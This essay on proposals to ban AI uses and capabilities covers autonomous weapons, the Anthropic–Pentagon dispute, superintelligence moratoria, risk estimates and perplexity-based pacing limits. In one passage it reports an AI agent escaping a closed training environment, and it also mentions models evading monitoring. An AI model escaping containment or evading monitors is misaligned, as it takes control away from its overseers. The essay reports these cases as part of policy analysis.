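Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and would not kill out of revenge for a dead friend. He cites a 2006 survey by a US Army mental health team, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He nevertheless supported a conditional ban, in the form of a moratorium until the technology met the standards of international law.

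Suppose an army has to take a town with 2,000 civilians, and soldiers would kill 40 of them by mistake while autonomous weapons would kill 25. Each civilian's risk of death is 2% with soldiers and 1.25% with machines. If the residents could choose, most would probably choose the machines. In 2016 the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher similarly denied that victims lose more dignity when an autonomous weapon kills them than when a bomber crew does, and he thought the concept of dignity was being stretched too far.

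The German judgment on hijacked airliners doesn't support the dignity argument here. The court refused to trade lives against each other, and the law it struck down would have let the state kill innocent passengers to save other people. In the town, the army endangers the same 2,000 people whichever method it chooses, so using the safer one doesn't sacrifice anyone for anyone else. Insisting on soldiers means telling the residents that they must accept a higher risk for the sake of their own dignity. This is dignity as constraint, and it is even harder to defend here than in Wackenheim's case, because he lost only his job and the residents could lose their lives.

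The example assumes that the army would use the machines in the same battles, and with the same care, as it uses soldiers. But the army might fight more often because fewer of its own soldiers would die, so total civilian deaths could rise even if each attack killed fewer civilians. Nobody can determine in a laboratory whether this would happen.

### The laws of war and the responsibility gap

Two other objections do not depend on a theory of dignity. One is that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the laws of war. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not attack someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can recognise a tank from camera images fairly easily, but it has much more difficulty telling a fighter from a farmer who carries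 a rifle to protect his goats, or judging whether the military advantage of destroying a bridge justifies the expected civilian deaths.

This objection depends on how well a weapon performs, so it supports a strict test for each weapon and a moratorium on those that fail. It also applies to some uses and not others, since a weapon that is lawful against submarines may be unlawful in a market.

The other objection is the responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon kills prisoners, the programmers can say they warned the army that it might behave unexpectedly, and the commander can say she could not have predicted this attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and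 concluded that armies may not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to make their commander's control uncertain but not enough to bear the blame.

Institutions can fill much of this gap. A law could make the commander answerable for releasing a weapon whose behaviour she could not predict, and could make the state pay compensation regardless of who was at fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridge engineers already handle a similar problem. Regulators set a tolerable rate of failure, and someone is to blame if a bridge doesn't meet that standard, but some deaths will be nobody's fault even when it does.

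Human decisions don't guarantee accountability either. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people, but prosecutors charged no one. The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to demand better rules rather than a permanent ban.

Another objection concerns political power. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd usually needs soldiers willing to do it. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Weapons that choose and attack people on their own would remove this check, and the better they worked, the more completely they would remove it. This objection rests on distrust of whoever gives the orders. It supports banning weapons that target people, especially their use by police and security forces, but not banning guns that shoot down missiles.

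### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how far principled opposition shapes public opinion. Between January and March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study, 1,000 each in five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland), the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Taiwan.

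The researchers measured principled opposition by asking people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with three statements:

- Machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.
- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

Participants also rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Participants in every country rated the defence system least appropriate. The table gives average ratings from five of the countries.

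| Country | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | Autonomous defence system is appropriate | Analysing satellite images is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.52 | 3.89 | 5.08 |
| Germany | 5.65 | 4.15 | 5.33 |
| United States | 5.15 | 4.31 | 5.22 |
| Spain | 5.71 | 4.87 | 5.30 |
| Taiwan | 5.36 | 5.06 | 5.40 |

The autonomous system scored below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. So in most of these countries, people agreed on average that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, but then rated one as more appropriate than not.

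One explanation is that the system was defensive, so people may have imagined it stopping an invasion. Another is that all three statements about principle were worded in the same direction, and people tend to agree with the statements a survey gives them. The answers may also show that many people sincerely hold the principle but allow exceptions, in which case it is not categorical for them.

Across all six uses combined, principled opposition barely predicted people's support. The strongest predictor was the belief that AI is good for society, followed by willingness to accept military force in general. For the autonomous system alone, people with stronger principled opposition did support it less, but the link between support and belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong. The survey therefore suggests that a ban limited to autonomous killing would have much more public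 support than a ban on military AI. It is weaker evidence that the public rejects autonomous weapons whatever the circumstances.

### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most governments that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and put conditions on the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed a detailed version in 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and weapons designed or used to attack people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets, area and time of operation, and use near civilians. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

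The ICRC's two bans have different grounds. The ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how they perform, so a weapon that became predictable would be regulated instead of banned. The ban on using these weapons to attack people would remain however well they worked. The arguments from dignity, mercy and political power are also strongest against attacks on people, so the ICRC has drawn the line in a sensible place.

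The conditions in the second tier address the problem of the artillery officer. A commander who may use a weapon only for a short time, in a small area and against military equipment can judge the particular attack. Campaigners call this "meaningful human control". The phrase is vague, but limits on time and area could let a court check whether a commander had such control.

Some governments prefer a first tier that bans only weapons that cannot comply with existing law. That would change little, because using such weapons is already illegal. A ban on targeting people would add a new rule, which is why military powers find it harder to accept.

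### Geneva, November 2026

In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by the end of 2026. The main opportunity to agree on one was the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

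The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, according in part to its announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty, and neither implies support for a complete ban. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules and wanted the negotiations finished within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

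Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand.

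At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by 3:30. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the states will then decide whether it should be binding.

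Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view is defensible if the experts produce a good text that states can later adopt elsewhere. But Russia and the United States keep their veto within the convention, and Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them in another forum.

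### Why states banned blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 members of the same convention agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to depend on them. The ban is narrow, and armies may still use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, even though these can blind someone by accident. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and they gave up very little by doing so.

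The laser ban also supports the dignity argument in one respect. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy but may not use a laser to blind him, so being a legitimate target does not make every method of attack acceptable. However, the objection to blinding concerns the victim's lifelong suffering, not who or what selected him as a target.

Landmines were harder to ban because many armies used them. In 1996 the convention's members agreed only to restrict them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and in December 1997, 122 of them signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Mines set off only by vehicles remained legal. The case for the ban was easy to understand, since mines kill soldiers and children alike and may still do so decades after a war.

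The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty, but it still discouraged the use and sale of mines for many years. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. States that accept a ban in peacetime may no longer be willing to accept it when they fear an invasion.

These precedents suggest that states accept a ban most readily when the weapon is easy to define and they can do without it. Autonomous weapons fit neither condition well. Autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, as Rosert and Sauer pointed out in 2021, and a software update may be enough to add it. An inspector examining a drone may be unable to tell whether a pilot has to approve its attacks. Autonomy is also valuable in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals, because it lets a drone complete an attack after losing contact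 with its pilot.

States would be most likely to agree to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because their armies could keep autonomous defences against missiles, drones and tanks. They could negotiate the ban outside the convention, as they did with landmines. The treaty would probably not bind Russia or the United States at first, though it might make these weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

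### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the diplomats argued, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set its own limits by contract. It was already a supplier to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes uses such as intelligence analysis and simulation, but Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

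In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" accept, Fortune (2026) reported.

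The company justified its two limits by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The objection to autonomous weapons depends on how well AI performs, so it would support a moratorium. The objection to surveillance is one of principle, and it grows stronger as AI improves. Amodei noted in his statement that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

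Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell answered that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a supplier that can forbid a use can also later permit it. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said that its only concerns were the two exceptions.

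However, refusing to supply something is different from commanding an army, because a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy from someone else. The Pentagon did, making a deal with OpenAI within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The government went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful punishment for the company's criticism. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

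On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It worried that restricted models might stop working during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Anthropic petitioned the court again on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

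The dispute shows how little a company's ban can do on its own. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and the department can still turn to competitors, which Anthropic's limit doesn't bind. A law would bind every supplier and would be made by people voters can remove. But "any lawful use" excludes only what the law prohibits, and the states meeting in Geneva have put off deciding whether there will be a binding law on autonomous weapons.

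## Proposals to ban capabilities, from superintelligence to systems that could suffer

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon limited what a customer could do with an existing model. A capability ban applies earlier, because it forbids anyone to build a system that can do a certain thing, whatever its intended use.

A ban on a capability stops good uses along with bad ones. If a system that can design cancer drugs can also design viruses, the ban applies to a hospital that wants the drugs as well as to a terrorist who wants the viruses. The EU avoided this problem with nudifiers by banning certain outputs and leaving the capability lawful. Supporters of capability bans answer that some systems would be dangerous even if nobody intended harm, so a rule about their use would come too late.

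A capability ban also needs a threshold that someone can measure before a system crosses it. An inspector can visit a shop to find out whether it scans customers' faces, but nobody can tell from a half-trained model what it will be able to do in three months. People who draft capability bans therefore often limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, and hope that it tracks the ability they fear.

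### Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public has also given its firm support, which the statement calls "buy-in". It now has more than 71,000 signatories. An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

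This is a conditional ban, and such bans sometimes end. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of them under containment rules. The biologists could test their containment on harmless bacteria, but it is less clear how anyone could show that a superintelligence is controllable without building one. The statement also doesn't say who would decide that a consensus exists.

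A halt might slow the research needed to lift it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), observes that progress on AI safety has usually been intertwined with general progress in AI. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only when companies built models that reason in writing. Supporters of a halt can reply that researchers are far from understanding the models they already have and could spend years studying them.

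Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want stricter controls. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everybody. They propose a treaty that would put advanced AI chips under international monitoring. Nobody could keep more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without being monitored, and publishing research on more efficient AI methods would be illegal. If a country kept building a forbidden data centre despite warnings, they say, other countries should be ready to destroy it.

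Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately set the limit low, at eight chips, because they think no one knows what level is dangerous. Their argument depends on how little people understand AI today, so their ban is in principle conditional too. But they are so pessimistic about meeting the condition soon that the ban would work much like a categorical one.

### Red lines and nuclear weapons

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, began in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people, including Pachocki, have signed it. They urge governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", in effect a categorical ban. They do not endorse any particular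 red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

Their examples are often less absolute than the definition. One would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company could build a self-improving system if someone authorised each step. Another would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure, which allows a controlled release. These are closer to safety rules than to outright bans, and how much they prohibit depends on what counts as authorisation or control. This vagueness helps explain why the call could attract both employees of AI companies and people who want those companies to stop.

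In a stricter example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limits a use rather than a capability, but the reason is also that nobody could correct a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

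The rule is categorical, with no exception for software that performs better than Petrov. A government that obeys it gives up only a few minutes. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in 2019 that those minutes matter, because if new missiles leave a president too little time to respond, the United States may need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. But a country can also guarantee retaliation by hiding its missiles in submarines, without trusting a program with the decision.

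The agreement's larger weakness is how much it leaves out. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) point out in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that AI could help a country find its enemy's hidden launch sites. The enemy would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even with humans in charge on both sides. A president with five minutes to respond to a confident warning from an AI system may also be making the decision in name only.

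### Systems that could suffer

Thomas Metzinger, who objected when the EU's expert group dropped its red lines, has proposed a ban to protect AI systems themselves. His 2021 article "Artificial Suffering" calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at or knowingly risks creating artificial conscious experience, which he calls "synthetic phenomenology". New evidence could end the moratorium early, extend it or narrow it to particular kinds of experience.

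Metzinger thinks that a system can suffer if it meets four conditions:

- It is conscious.
- It has a model of itself, so that experiences seem to belong to it.
- Some of its states are bad for it, for instance because its goals are frustrated.
- It cannot recognise its self-model as a model, so it cannot distance itself from these states.

He also worries about scale, because a company could copy a suffering program a million times in an afternoon without knowing that it suffered. Deleting the copies would end their suffering but not undo it, and might be wrong if they had an interest in continuing to exist.

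Banning AI systems that could suffer may mean giving up fewer benefits than banning superintelligence. The intelligence that would let an AI cure cancer is also what would make it dangerous, so developers can't remove the dangerous ability and keep the benefit. Consciousness may not be needed for any of the work people want from AI, in which case developers would lose little by avoiding it.

Metzinger's threshold is much harder to apply, because no test for consciousness in a machine is accepted. Since it covers only what is done "knowingly", companies also benefit from never investigating. A regulator could instead ban any system that is possibly conscious under some respectable theory, but that might include large language models now in use, and the ban would then require giving up as much as a ban on superintelligence would. A duty to investigate, combined with a ban on deliberately building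 systems that have the features Metzinger lists, would be a more sensible start.

### When failure cannot be undone

The main argument for banning superintelligence is that a failure would be irreversible. When an ordinary product fails, people repair the damage and the company learns from its mistake, but nobody could do either if humanity died out or permanently lost control of its future.

Suppose that building superintelligence is worth B if it succeeds, that an irreversible failure costs L, and that p is the chance of failure. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive only if

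p < B / (B + L).

If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, going ahead has a positive expected value as long as the chance of failure is below 10%. If the loss is 999 times as large, the limit is 0.1%. The limit applies to the whole project, so a small risk taken repeatedly can exceed it. If each of 20 successive models carried an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2%.

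Physicists working on the atomic bomb during the Second World War faced a similar decision when they considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance was more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, later said there had never been any such probability, because the physics ruled the reaction out. The physicists had equations for how fast the air would lose heat, but nobody has comparable equations for how a superintelligence would behave.

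### Can anyone estimate the risk that finely?

If the limit is 0.1%, a developer has to distinguish an acceptable risk of 0.05% from an unacceptable one of 0.2%. Engineers can sometimes do this by testing. To be 95% confident that a part fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Developers could not test a superintelligence this way, because if it escaped human control in one trial, they could not run another.

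When engineers cannot test a whole system, they break a disaster down into smaller failures and estimate the chance of each one. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactors, which made this method famous, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 years in total and five cores had melted, or about one for every 2,900 years of operation. The comparison is rough, because the study covered American designs and three of the five cores melted at Fukushima after the same tsunami. But it suggests that careful experts can be wrong by a factor of seven about a machine that people designed and understood.

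In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts examined how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI. They explain that the nuclear method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. Test scores don't solve this problem, because they measure whether a model can do something, not how likely that is to harm anyone. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is.

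Jackson and colleagues also note that most current models treat the separate estimates as independent, which is rarely justified and can greatly understate the risk. For example, a catastrophe might require three safeguards to fail, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.1%, exactly at the limit, if the failures are independent, but 10% if one hidden flaw would defeat all three.

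Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 5% on one question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Many respondents gave far lower figures, and few had any training in forecasting.

If the loss really is 999 times the gain, uncertainty about the danger is a reason to stop, although one objection to a ban is that the danger is speculative. Someone who is 90% sure that there is no danger, but gives a 10% chance to the researchers' median being right, should estimate the risk at 0.5%, which is five times the 0.1% limit. To get below the limit, that person would have to be more than 98% sure that there is no danger.

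The figure of 999 is the weak point, because nobody has measured B or L. Someone who expects superintelligence to end disease and poverty may put the loss at only nine times the gain, and could then accept the researchers' 5% and still want to go ahead. The formula shows which assumptions a defender of either policy needs, but those assumptions have to be justified separately.

### Three objections and some replies

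A critic can say that the formula forbids too much, because anyone can imagine almost any technology ending the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Under the formula, even a tiny chance of that would have justified a ban if L were large enough.

The best reply is that an imagined disaster should count only if there is a plausible way for it to happen and no good evidence against it. The collider disaster fails this test because for billions of years cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the stars with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying them. There is no similar record for machines more capable than people, and there is some evidence that people cannot reliably control even weaker ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than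 people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. That incident was far less serious than extinction, but it makes loss of control more plausible.

A ban could also cause an irreversible loss, for example if a government used the powers needed for enforcement to make itself impossible to remove. Supporters of a ban have to weigh that risk too, and it is a good reason to monitor large data centres but not people's laptops.

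Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if superintelligence would save one in ten of them, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive now, so a year's delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. This counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

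The reply works only if the year's delay reduces the risk. A moratorium during which nobody learns anything about control would lead to 6 million deaths and leave the risk unchanged. Anyone who proposes one should therefore say what researchers would do during it and how to fund that work.

The most practical objection is that a ban favours those who ignore it. If careful companies stop, careless ones or hostile governments may build superintelligence first. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, such as systems that find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers do. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

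If the danger is loss of control, however, a government that breaks the ban puts itself at risk along with everyone else, which gives it a selfish reason to comply. Landmine bans lack this incentive because an army that keeps its mines gains an advantage over one that gives them up. The incentive is weaker if a government thinks its own scientists can keep control, as ambitious governments tend to. A ban by one country alone is therefore hard to defend on this ground, while a verifiable treaty is much easier to defend.

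### May a few companies accept the risk for everyone?

Risking people's lives without their consent can wrong them even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises technology companies for pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". A 0.1% chance of killing everyone means about 8 million expected deaths, and most of the people at risk have no say in what a few companies in California and China do.

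The obvious difficulty is that people impose risks on each other all the time. Every driver might kill a pedestrian, and nobody could drive if it required every pedestrian's consent. But most people benefit from roads, drivers and pedestrians are often the same people, and elected legislatures set the speed limits. An injured pedestrian can also claim compensation, which Calabresi and Melamed call protection by a liability rule. No liability rule can protect people against extinction, because nobody would be left to award or receive compensation.

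That leaves collective consent, which the statement's condition of public buy-in requires. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that, in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Surveys about AI are weak evidence of what people would accept once they could see the benefits. Still, the burden of proof is on those who want to impose the risk, and 5% support falls far short of public buy-in.

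Someone with a fatal illness could object that she has not consented to a ban either. If a cure was likely, stopping the people who would have found it does her a serious wrong. So the argument from consent does not by itself favour a ban. It better supports leaving the decision to a public body that answers to both the patient and everyone the cure would endanger. But it is unclear which public that body should represent, since American voters cannot consent on behalf of Indonesians.

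Consent would remove this objection, but it might remain even if superintelligence were safe. In the post that set out OpenAI's proposal for limits, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A superintelligence could be kind to people and still make all the important decisions for them. That objection is based on principle, so a scientific consensus on safety would not answer it.

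### What the companies have promised

The leading AI companies manage these risks with safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it and adds safeguards if the model has it. For instance, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might have to filter the model's answers and protect it better against theft. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". With that qualification, the thresholds are a form of risk management, because a company may cross one once its safeguards are good enough.

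A framework can contain a conditional ban at its highest levels. If a model reaches OpenAI's critical level for cyberattacks, the company's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Jackson and colleagues distinguish red lines from risk management. The red-line tradition comes partly from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and it treats some risks as intolerable however well they are managed. They find that most AI thresholds are still too vague to enforce consistently. For example, "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon identifies the right concern but gives no number. California's law on advanced AI defines the harm more exactly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but a regulator still has to estimate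 how likely a given model is to cause such harm. Jackson and colleagues also describe earlier work that would combine firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. That division is sensible as long as engineers can rule out the unacceptable events.

A company also writes its own framework, tests its own models and can change the rules when they become expensive to follow. Pachocki wants these commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. He does not think any company understands its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

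### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman, its chief executive, and Brockman, its president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

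They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so the proposed limit would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

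Perplexity is a reasonable starting point because, unlike "meaningful uplift", it is a number. But it describes a model after pretraining on a huge collection of text. It does not measure what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes the drawbacks in detail.

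Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's scale of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

The measure is also easy to game. A company could adjust its training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this but might miss a subtler change.

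Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only measure, which nobody had proposed. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had himself named advances outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan would add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits, though both could lose business to a competitor that accepted no limits.

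A limit on perplexity alone might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that downloadable reasoning models improve about half as fast when their perplexity stays the same as the best such models do overall. At that rate, two years of progress would take almost four. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is not sure that it applies to the leading companies' models.

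Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If the limit ended, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They still support the proposal because an imperfect standard can improve and the delay is useful in the meantime.

### Checking who obeys

The organisers of the Global Call suggest an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also cite the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. An AI system's abilities are harder to count than a stockpile, and the system can be copied onto a hard disk. Yudkowsky and Soares want to count chips, the closest equivalent to a stockpile in AI, because training a leading model takes a great many of them and they use a lot of electricity. But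 better algorithms get more out of each chip, so the number that is safe to allow would have to keep falling.

Another approach is to check what companies use their chips for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run and publish the share of their computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They admit that the logs alone would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown, but think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors could then confirm a fall as large as the one in the example, but they might still miss a secret project, since 6% of a million chips is 60,000.

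Someone also has to decide which jobs count as capability research, since a company could describe almost any experiment as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they treat small jobs as negligible. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but it would prevent the company from using spare chips to make its models safer.

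Metzinger's moratorium would be the hardest of these bans to verify, because inspectors could count the chips, read the logs and examine every number inside a model and still not know whether it suffers.
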